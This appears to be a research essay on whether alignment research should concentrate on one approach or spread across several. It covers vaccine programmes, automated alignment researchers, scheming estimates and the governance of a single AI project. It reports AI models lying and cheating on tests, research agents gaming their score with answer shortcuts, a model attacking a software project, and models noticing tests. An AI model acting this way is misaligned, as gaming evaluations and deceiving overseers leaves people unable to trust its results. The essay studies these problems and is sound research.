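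The programme, Operation Warp Speed, did aim for variety. Its chief operating officer told the Senate that it had planned to back two candidates for each of four technologies, and that it advanced six vaccines in parallel (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). The threshold for each vaccine was high, because each needed factories and a trial with 30,000 to 50,000 people. But the programme awarded more than $31 billion in contracts for vaccines and treatments, so it could afford to get several candidates past the threshold at once.

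By August 2021 regulators had authorised three of the programme's vaccines, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. If the candidates had been independent, the model's figures would imply that each had about a 10% chance of success, and that six of them had slightly less than a 50% chance of producing at least one vaccine. The programme may have been lucky, or it may have picked unusually good candidates.

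The first two vaccines that regulators authorised, from Pfizer and Moderna, used mRNA, so a programme that had funded only mRNA vaccines would have succeeded. But the technology was new, and nobody knew whether it would work when the government committed the money.

One of these two successes was also fairly independent of the programme. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, told BioCentury that Pfizer took all the financial risk and made its own technical decisions with its partner BioNTech, while the programme worked with the other five companies day to day.

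### The case for concentrating in alignment

In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Leike had been nervous in early 2025, because models with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests. Anthropic then created training data to reduce misbehaviour by models acting as agents, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of this misbehaviour in its tests fell to almost zero. Automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result, also found large improvements within six months. Those models are now old, but Leike's main lesson was that simple changes to training had worked very well.

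Leike also thinks that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still understand such a model's work, so they could improve their methods step by step.

If Leike's argument is right, two of the conditions for concentration hold, because there is good evidence for the dominant approach and developers get feedback quickly enough to correct their mistakes. Leike does not tell anyone to abandon other approaches, however.

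Some researchers outside the company have become more optimistic too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso expects AI to improve smoothly, without any new model gaining a decisive advantage, so that developers can learn from many failures. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

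Another argument is that agreement can be a good sign. According to John Wentworth, he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came to alignment from very different directions and ended up working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. If researchers arrive at similar agendas because each finds them the most promising, it would be odd to ask some of them to do something else just for variety. They may also have needed years of work on the problem to see where the main obstacle was.

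Agreement among researchers about which problem is most important is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose a field has ten possible research problems, one of which is the most important. Each researcher has a 40% chance of picking it and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If three researchers independently pick the same problem, there is a 96% chance that it is the most important one. If two of them copied the third, the chance is only 40%.

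Researchers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The three alignment researchers had agreed on a question, which leaves room for different ways of answering it.

### The case against

The evidence for the dominant approach is strong for today's systems but weak for the systems that people worry about most. Leike's evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. In the post, he calls this alignment "on easy mode" and says that aligning superhuman systems is an unsolved problem. His team also spent much of 2025 on supervising tasks that are hard to do and hard to judge, without making much progress.

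Others who are impressed by recent progress make the same distinction. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned, but he titled an essay on the subject *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that methods for supervising more capable models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

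Six months after Leike's post, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. This suggests that a score of almost zero on one kind of misbehaviour is not enough evidence to stop looking for alternatives. It doesn't refute Leike, who had warned against too much optimism.

Hundreds of people already work on iterative alignment, the dominant approach, so moving a few of them to alternatives would also hardly slow it down if returns diminish as in the first ten-team example. A theoretical agenda, or one that works on small models, can start with a few people. A rival that has to train its own frontier models would divert more resources, because its threshold is likely to be high.

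Leaving the alternatives until later is risky, because a field that settles on one approach too early may have no one left who can revive the others. Los Alamos could switch to implosion quickly because it already had people working on it. For alignment, a similar arrangement seems better than either an even split or complete concentration. Most researchers could improve the methods that work now, while smaller groups develop alternatives that are likely to fail under different conditions.

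### Can anyone tell which approach worked?

Kitcher assumes that once the chemists have an answer, they can recognise whether it is correct. For rival theories, Kitcher similarly assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, so a community that divides its efforts never chooses the wrong theory. The paper calls this assumption very optimistic.

This assumption is reasonable for vaccines, because researchers can give a vaccine to half the people in a large trial and count how many in each half fall ill. The companies in Operation Warp Speed agreed to measure their results in the same way so that the government could compare them. A vaccine also can't detect that it is in a trial. Los Alamos had an even clearer test, which was whether the implosion bomb exploded.

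An alignment project could fund an approach that works but then use one that doesn't. In the example with six teams on A and four on B, there is a 51% chance that exactly one approach works and a 16% chance that both do. If the project can't tell which approach works and chooses at random, it ends up with a working one only 42% of the time, compared with 58% if all ten teams work on A. The split is better only if the project chooses correctly at least 83% of the time when exactly one approach works.

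Trying more approaches can make a false success more likely. Suppose ten approaches all fail to make a system safe, but a flawed test passes each of them 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 65%, compared with 10% for a project that tried only one. If each approach must also pass a second test, with the same error rate but independent errors, the 65% falls to just under 10%. A project that supports several approaches therefore needs several kinds of test.

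In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike argued that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. This is plainly true of some alignment work, such as finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave. In the 2026 post, Leike lists several other areas where researchers can measure progress and gives an example of checking a suspicious result. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to notice tests. The final model noticed tests less often and was also better aligned, so its good behaviour probably wasn't just a reaction to being tested.

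But Leike expects this to become harder. Once people can't follow what a model is doing, improving it will be like raising a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. Researchers already have trouble with existing models, as the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends parallel work when the early stages can substantially reduce uncertainty about which option is best. If early tests of alignment approaches can't do that, the usual argument for a portfolio is much weaker.

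One way around the problem is to combine approaches, as the Manhattan Project did with its uranium plants. If A and B don't interfere with each other when used on the same system, and either is enough to keep it safe, developers get the full 67% without knowing which one worked. This suits techniques such as monitoring, which developers can add to almost any model. But a developer would have to choose between Scientist AI and a model trained in the usual way, and so would need to know which was safer.

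## Do AI researchers widen or narrow the range of ideas?

Spreading a field across several approaches is hard while good researchers are scarce. That could change if AI agents take over much of the work, as Jan Leike hopes. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. A project could run thousands of them and staff every approach anyone has thought of. But they might all be copies of one model, and such copies may tend to have the same ideas.

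### Nine agents on one problem

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalisation. A small, weak model labelled which of two chat answers was better, often wrongly, and a stronger model learned from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that made the stronger model as good as if all the labels had been correct. Their score was:

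performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the stronger model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents had the advantage of being able to invent new methods. They could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test itself.

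Each agent had its own deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight the training gave to each example. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents with no starting direction. To compare the two teams, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, then calculated the entropy of the families in use at each moment.

The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents given different directions kept using varied methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even the undirected team scored almost three times as high as the two people. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two teams.

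The agents did much worse with more detailed guidance, when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible did not work.

The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and they also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Testing on a different set of problems, the usual way to catch such tricks, did not expose them because the same shortcuts worked there too.

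### Did the ideas work elsewhere?

The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on while developing it. Another method recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, an older production model. The idea improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspect they implemented it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model to evaluate each answer. One failed attempt with a lower-scoring idea is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't transfer to production models, but it shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee transfer.

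A later attempt on a larger model went better. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Claude Sonnet 5 had worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score in an alignment audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. The agent could only create training data, not propose new training methods.

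### Variety that doesn't last

The main experiment in that study covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, a team of five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small model on several benchmarks at once. In all ten cases, the model trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

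The agents tried 1,601 methods, but the methods for each failure varied little. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, where one method already dominated for each failure. On jailbreaks, however, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it did better than their earlier methods.

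It isn't clear that the narrowing did any harm. The agents' scores kept rising as the variety of their ideas slowly fell, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two. But the agents made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, while many teams were still exploring. Exploration may have produced this progress, or the first improvements may just be the easiest.

In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of different starting points. They ran seven teams with no initial human idea, seven in which all five agents started with the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started with a different one. The effective number of method families (converted from entropy) was initially about 3.7 with different ideas and 2.8 with a shared idea, out of a possible eight. This difference disappeared after about 20 methods. In the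 second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3 families, and their scores were too close to separate.

The August result conflicts with the April one. This may be because the August agents started from finished proposals, which they could abandon if something else clearly worked better, while the April agents had only a vague direction to interpret. The two groups also worked on different problems. The August comparison is better evidence because it had seven teams of each kind, but it covers only one alignment failure. It does at least show that agents can start from five different points and soon converge on the same approach.

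A stricter rule produced unusual ideas. Chen and colleagues ran two teams that could train a method only if a judge model rated it surprising enough. The judges rated the winning methods much more novel than those of ordinary teams or human researchers, and the winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate automated audit, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

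The variety of tests had a clearer effect than the variety of ideas. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and had only one benchmark to improve on. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

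### New code, same idea

People can easily overlook this kind of narrowing. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a model and keep the edits that improve a score. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the text of the edits stayed as varied as at the start, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50–70%, so the agents were writing new code to do the same few things. By round 300, that score had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as results on separate tests.

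He and colleagues reduced the narrowing by 69% by making the system favour neglected kinds of change, reject ideas too similar to recent ones, and go back to an earlier version if results on a separate test lagged too far behind. These changes also raised by 84% the share of the improvement that carried over to tests no part of the system had used, with little or no loss of speed. The tasks were ordinary machine learning, such as training a small language model, so alignment problems might respond differently.

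The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. Judging the ideas one at a time would miss this repetition, so someone has to measure the variety of the whole collection.

Agents' ideas may become more alike when the agents discuss them. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups also converged sooner when more of their members talked to one another, much as scientists do in Zollman's model.

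Their most surprising result was that groups of agents playing experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, with an effective number of 4.65. Groups playing junior researchers of equal rank reached 8.08, although the experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality. So giving copies of a model different job titles doesn't necessarily give them different ideas. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell whether the ideas the expert groups missed were any good.

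### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

Similar ideas are a bigger problem when a project combines many results to decide whether a model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a project that uses its current agents to estimate the probability that the next, more capable model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current agents are not trying to sabotage the research, but argue that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong, even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

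In one example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned from human text. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the model is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is scheming, so each favourable paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones lower the odds to 1 to 4,096, or about 0.02%.

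Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that each paper would then be favourable with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that all ten papers are favourable is:

If the model is safe: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

If it is scheming: (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) + (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) = 0.0108

Almost all of the second figure comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is:

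(0.2 × 0.0108) / [(0.2 × 0.0108) + (0.8 × 0.107)] = 2.5%

This is about a hundred times the figure for independent papers. A project willing to deploy a model with a 1% chance of scheming would go ahead on the first calculation and stop on the second.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if the shared theory may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
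| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

The ten papers provide slightly more evidence than three independent ones would, and ninety more like them would barely change the chance of scheming. A single favourable paper that didn't depend on the theory would lower it far more, from 2.5% to about 1.2%.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, partly because agents share weights and training data. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. There may be far too many papers for anyone to work out which depend on the same assumption. A project could base its decision on a few key papers instead, but if an agent selected them, the project would be relying on that agent's judgement.

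A new model can also suddenly invalidate many papers that share an assumption. For example, if the next model learns to interfere with its own training, findings that depend on it being unable to do so will no longer hold.

Nobody has yet counted how often AI-written alignment papers share an error, but language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on tests.

### Can a project buy its way out?

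Cheap agents may also be part of the solution. In the August experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Researchers worried about the persona selection model could have one team of agents repeat all ten studies without it and another look for evidence against it. Navaie's pilot study suggests that people seldom do this sort of checking. As long as people review the most important results, they can also notice when agents keep making the same mistake and change the instructions.

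Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that much experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But he says at least some alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences.

This reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody has noticed. Once someone has pointed out that ten papers depend on the same theory, testing it only takes funding. A blind spot is harder to address, because the people who write the agents' starting directions may have it too. Anthropic's researchers wrote the nine directions in the April experiment, and could only list the kinds of method that occurred to them. Having more agents check the work wouldn't help much either if they are copies of the agent that produced it. A rule that rewards surprising ideas could lead an agent to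 question an assumption nobody had mentioned, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### AI tools and the topics scientists choose

Scientists in other fields have used simpler AI tools for decades, so there is more evidence about how those tools affect which topics scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, January 2026) covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model identified about 311,000 of them as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't.

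To measure the breadth of the research, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew batches of papers and calculated:

knowledge extent = largest distance from the centre of the batch to any paper in it

The typical batch of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than a batch of other papers. One unusual paper can change a measure this simple, but the AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, and the range narrowed in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues think scientists who use AI move towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

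The study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. Science would become narrower only if AI papers replaced more varied ones instead of adding to them, which is plausible given how much AI seems to help a scientist's career. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, and the study left out computer science, the field closest to alignment.

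AlphaFold2, an AI tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. In 2021 it gave biologists hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15–40%, relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. This still fits Hao and colleagues' explanation. If AI research goes where the data is, a tool that supplies data on neglected subjects should draw researchers to them.

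Benchmarks may play the same role in alignment as data does in biology. The August agents could work on sycophancy and deception because people had already built tests for both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the title of the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). An agent has no score to improve if nobody knows how to measure the failure. Cheap agents could therefore produce hundreds of methods against sycophancy and none against a problem without a benchmark.

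Wen and colleagues hope that people will use the time they save to work on vaguer and riskier questions, which would broaden the field. Agents could also help by designing tests for neglected failures, as AlphaFold did by supplying missing protein structures. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such measures eventually, but warn that their flaws may be harder to spot than those in measures people design. Every method that agents then developed to improve a flawed measure would inherit the flaw.

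## Would a single AI project converge on one approach, and could it prevent this?

Competing companies can each choose their own measures of safety, but a single dominant project would probably have one management deciding whom to hire, which experiments get computing time and what counts as success. A mistake in any of these decisions could affect nearly all alignment research on advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from today's AI companies, which already make these decisions for their own staff.

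### How a project could narrow its own research

A project may keep the people who agree with it and lose the rest. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement he had with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere past human level. He now suspects an "evaporative cooling effect" at AI companies, in which the researchers who stay are those who trust models to generalise well.

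This is one person's impression, but the effect could be stronger in a single project, because a sceptic who left would have no other frontier developer to join. Few experienced people might remain outside it, too. The founding post of Resolution, Irving's new organisation, says a shortage of experienced researchers is already making it hard to spend the available money on new teams. Resolution plans to employ only 40 to 80 people within two years, but still worries about making the shortage worse.

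The way a single project allocates computing time could also narrow research. If one committee ranks every proposal, the same kind of proposal can come last each time, even if each decision is reasonable. The main evidence for this is a disputed analogy with nuclear fusion, made in the comments on Forethought's essay about merging Western AGI projects (Davidson and Hadshar, 2024, updated 2025). One commenter argued that fusion research slowed drastically after supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won government funding and kept it for about half a century. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, so the difficulty probably led to centralisation rather than the other way round. A third pointed out that about half of today's fusion companies seem to use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s. That suggests the field dropped some designs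 too early, but none of them has yet produced a working power station.

There is better evidence that researchers converge on tools and success measures. Irving argues that AI companies do hardly any alignment theory because decades of machine learning have taught their staff that experiments work. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which also shows how widely researchers can share a way of measuring success. But those papers came from many organisations, so a field can evidently converge without being under a single management.

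Finally, a project has to align the model it is already building. It can easily add a method that adjusts this model, while Scientist AI would require it to build a different kind of system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. Companies may have passed over debate because it fits badly with how they train models, or because it doesn't work well enough yet. Irving says that today's models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy collapses.

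Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets". They are recruiting for an alternative, which gives them an incentive to believe this. If they are right, several companies have narrowed their research even while competing, so keeping companies separate would not be enough to prevent narrowing.

### Could one project afford more variety?

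Competition could even contribute to the narrowing. Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. During a temporary pause, a developer might accept a method that was two to ten times slower, but it would be very unlikely to do so in a race. A single project with a secure lead could accept the extra time and expense (the "safety tax"), and one of Davidson and Hadshar's commenters adds that it could stop to investigate an early sign of scheming.

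Davidson and Hadshar doubt the lead would be secure. Combining all Western computing power might speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model. If the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it could find a pause politically difficult even with a large lead. Teams inside the project might also race one another. Regulation could slow several companies without merging them.

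Davidson and Hadshar say that competition can also reward safety. Companies have reasons to scrutinise their rivals, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The evidence for this is mixed. One critic in the comments said that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson accepted the point but didn't expect a government-led project to do much better by default.

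Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the quality of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. In later comments, Davidson guessed that two projects would be better than either one or six.

### Three arrangements compared

The same critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it, one misaligned system could be fatal even if all the others are aligned. More projects mean more draws, so the critic argued for as few projects as possible.

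Davidson replied that a single responsible company might make up for less responsible ones by finding and sharing a way to align advanced AI, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power. The critic gave a shared solution a 75% chance of making a real difference to the risk, and convincing evidence a 30% chance, but doubted that companies would give their competitors such valuable knowledge.

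The urn argument assumes that the draws are at least partly independent. Companies that all use one recipe are closer to drawing a single ball and copying it. Suppose, as an invented example, that every approach has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system that passes that approach's own checks. Three companies with the same recipe fail together, while three with different recipes fail independently. Now suppose a single project has three rival teams and builds one team's system. If each of the other two teams independently has a 50% chance of finding the fault, a misaligned system gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

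| Arrangement | At least one misaligned system gets through | Every system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, one recipe | 20% | 20% |
| Three companies, different recipes | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Three companies, different recipes, each checked by the other two | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| One project, rival teams that can block a release | 5% | 5% |
| One project, rival teams that the managers overrule | 20% | 20% |

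If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, different recipes make things worse unless the companies also check one another, but they are by far the best arrangement if one aligned system could protect everyone. Pluralists therefore have to say which case they expect, because variety among deployed systems can have the opposite effect from variety among the people checking a system. The single project does well in the first column only because it releases one system and its managers listen to objections. Errors in real checks would also be correlated, which would make every arrangement that relies on checks look worse.

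Today's AI companies share some parts of their approach but not others. The leading companies plan to use a similar mix of methods, but Irving says they train a model's character differently. Anthropic tries to give its models a general sense of good behaviour plus a few strict rules. OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. The companies' safeguards against misuse also differ. Nobody has shown whether these differences make the models fail in different situations.

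Davidson and Hadshar also mention a hybrid in which a central project would only pre-train models and test their safety, then share slightly less advanced ones with several companies to fine-tune and sell. Their aim was to limit the project's power, but the hybrid would also allow some variety in alignment, because the companies could fine-tune the models differently. They would all start from the same base model, however, so any fault that the central safety tests couldn't detect would reach every company.

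### Keeping rival teams apart

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to give each agenda its own team does more to prevent convergence if the project also bars the teams from sharing early results. One team's bad luck or bad assumption then can't discourage the others from pursuing an approach. In models of research communities, though, such secrecy helps only under narrow conditions.

Resolution doesn't build frontier models, but it is probably the nearest thing to a single project with separate teams. A handful of research directors will control their own research, hiring and team culture, but Resolution has deliberately chosen not to isolate them and wants them to talk constantly. According to its founding post, partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For instance, learning theory might show when in training to intervene, while scalable oversight shows what behaviour to aim for.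 If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have about six exchanges before it arrives. Close contact also lets the other teams check whether an obstacle found by one affects them too.

A project could get much of the benefit of both collaboration and independence if its teams shared methods and known obstacles freely but, like the black-hole imaging teams, reached their verdicts on each system separately. Managers would also learn how often the teams really disagree.

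Separating teams can't remove assumptions they already shared when they joined, and the same managers still judge every team. Resolution's directors all report to Irving, so if Irving misjudges an approach, the director pursuing it may lose support, however independent the team is. This problem would be greater in a single dominant project, because a team that lost the project's support couldn't take its work to another frontier developer.

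### A protected budget for unpopular approaches

A project could also reserve part of its budget for approaches its managers consider less promising. If returns diminish, as in the ten-team example, this slows the favoured approach very little.

A protected budget would probably have to reserve staff and computing time as well as money. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to its models. They decided against it partly because they expected to be drawn into urgent work on current systems, even with a promise that they could pursue other approaches. They worry about the same pressure inside Resolution. To guard against it, the rules could, for example, set aside 10% of computing time for two years and prevent managers from reassigning the staff when a product is late.

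Managers can also change the rules. Davidson and Hadshar argue that checks and balances on a single project's power would be easier to abandon because the project would keep them as a matter of policy, not to survive competition. The same is true of a research budget. If one of several companies cancels an unpopular approach, a competitor may still pursue it, but a single project has no competitor. A government could make the budget a legal condition of the project's existence, though its officials would probably depend on the project's own experts for advice about what to fund.

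A single project is most likely to neglect approaches that nobody in charge has thought of. Its managers might also be tempted to count a slightly unusual version of the favoured approach as a rival. Letting outsiders choose among proposals, or drawing lots, would help prevent this mislabelling. But unfamiliar approaches would still be neglected if everyone who submits a proposal has the same picture of how AI could go wrong.

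### Outside auditors with real access

Outside investigators have already found things that a developer's tests didn't show, but their success depends on what they can access. In the search for a planted objective, only one team failed, and it was the only one without the model's weights and training data. To be a serious check on a single project, auditors would need the weights, the training data, a record of how the project trained the model, and the power to delay a release or at least publish their objections.

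Outsiders may struggle to get even ordinary access to models. Resolution expects that some of the most advanced models will be unavailable to most outsiders for long periods. Developers may refuse to share them with anyone who lacks expensive security, and may not always have the final say over access. A government-run project that treated its model as a military secret would probably be stricter.

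Qualified auditors are also scarce. The critic who proposed the urn argument guessed that fewer than 500 people, and possibly none, could verify a technical argument that one family of AI systems is aligned and another isn't. Davidson replied that everyone else could defer to a government body such as the UK's AISI. This would help the public decide whom to trust, but it wouldn't make that body more likely to spot an error, however many people deferred to it. Automated researchers may also soon produce more work than auditors can check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on how people could oversee that volume of code and experiments.

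Even with all this, auditors would miss any error that their tests can't reveal. Such errors are more likely to be shared if there is only one project, because almost anyone with experience of frontier models would have learned the job there. A project could reduce the problem by appointing several auditors who use different methods and choose their own tests.

### The Alignment Project

Governments and charities can support different approaches without anyone's permission. The largest public attempt is AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to a calculation in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

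The organisers wanted variety, and UK AISI chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards, which went to 60 projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. More than 800 applications had come from 466 institutions in 42 countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

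Three of the awards are very different from iterative alignment:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives for AI systems, including what developers should let a system remember or make it forget.
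- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict which kind of model their training will produce.

Some results have begun to appear. Bergemann and colleagues have written about encouraging AI systems to be honest and obedient when nobody knows their preferences or abilities, which closely matches the topic of their award. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites this work and describes a related gap in debate, where an AI system can argue honestly and still use the transcript to reveal information it shouldn't, which a judge who checked only for honesty would miss.

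Another early result came from testing a method that companies already favour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which the Alignment Project supported, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about an imaginary shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the practice decisions with ones that favoured profit.

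The two versions of the model knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making money, so a tester who only asked questions would have missed the change. The documents were a weak substitute for practice. A further set of practice decisions left out two of the charter's seven rules, and the model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter.

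OpenAI's own researchers also found that this kind of training had little effect in realistic situations, so an outside group wasn't needed to discover the weakness. Baines and colleagues had to rely on public descriptions of the method, and they say companies may do it differently. Public funding can pay for an independent experiment but can't make a company reveal what it is doing.

The fund's variety also has limits. Every project has to address one of two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. Sixty projects can therefore share one threat model, in which the danger comes from a misaligned system. A safety filter that works as intended but treats some groups of users unfairly would probably fall outside that model. The applications also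 went through a single selection process, whose criteria included feasibility and how easily someone could act on the results. The funders include AI companies, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the choice of projects, but the fund is less independent of the industry than it may look.

A separate public programme, run by the British research agency ARIA, may cover some of what the Alignment Project misses. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory and on formal verification, where researchers try to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. ARIA chooses these projects itself, although it also helps fund the Alignment Project.

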